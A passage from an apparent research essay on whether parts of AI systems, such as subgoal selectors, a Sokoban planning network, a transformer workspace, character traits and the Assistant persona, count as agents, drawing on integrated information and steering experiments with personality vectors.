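| Subgoal code | For the whole system, but hardly for the code | The policy that chooses codes adapts during training; a code doesn't |
| Sokoban plan | For the network, but the plan is closer to an intention | Unclear for the network, and more doubtful for the plan |
| Workspace | Not much, since its contents keep changing | No evidence that it does so by itself |
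| Character trait | Somewhat, since it predicts many answers | No |

Φ adds little to this comparison. It would be zero for the workspace within a single pass through a transformer. The Sokoban network has loops, so its Φ could be above zero, but calculating it would be impractical.

The subgoal system has the clearest division between levels, because one part chooses a subgoal and another carries it out. If the part that chooses keeps learning from rewards, it can reasonably be called an agent that controls a lower level. But researchers added that part, so it didn't emerge inside the network they had trained.

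Among the language-model examples, the Assistant is a better candidate for an agent than any single trait. Asking what a helpful assistant would want to do often helps predict a chatbot's answers, and the character can respond when a user explains that an action has a new effect. But the Assistant is the behaviour of the whole model, so this makes the model an agent, not any level inside it.

Kulveit's smaller AIs would need to be agents as well. If helpfulness and harmlessness were subagents, each should adjust its behavior in response to the other, as departments in a company might. The personality vectors that researchers combined by simple addition look more like independent settings. Traits that add up this way give us no reason to think they bargain with each other, though steering experiments can't rule out subagents elsewhere in the model.
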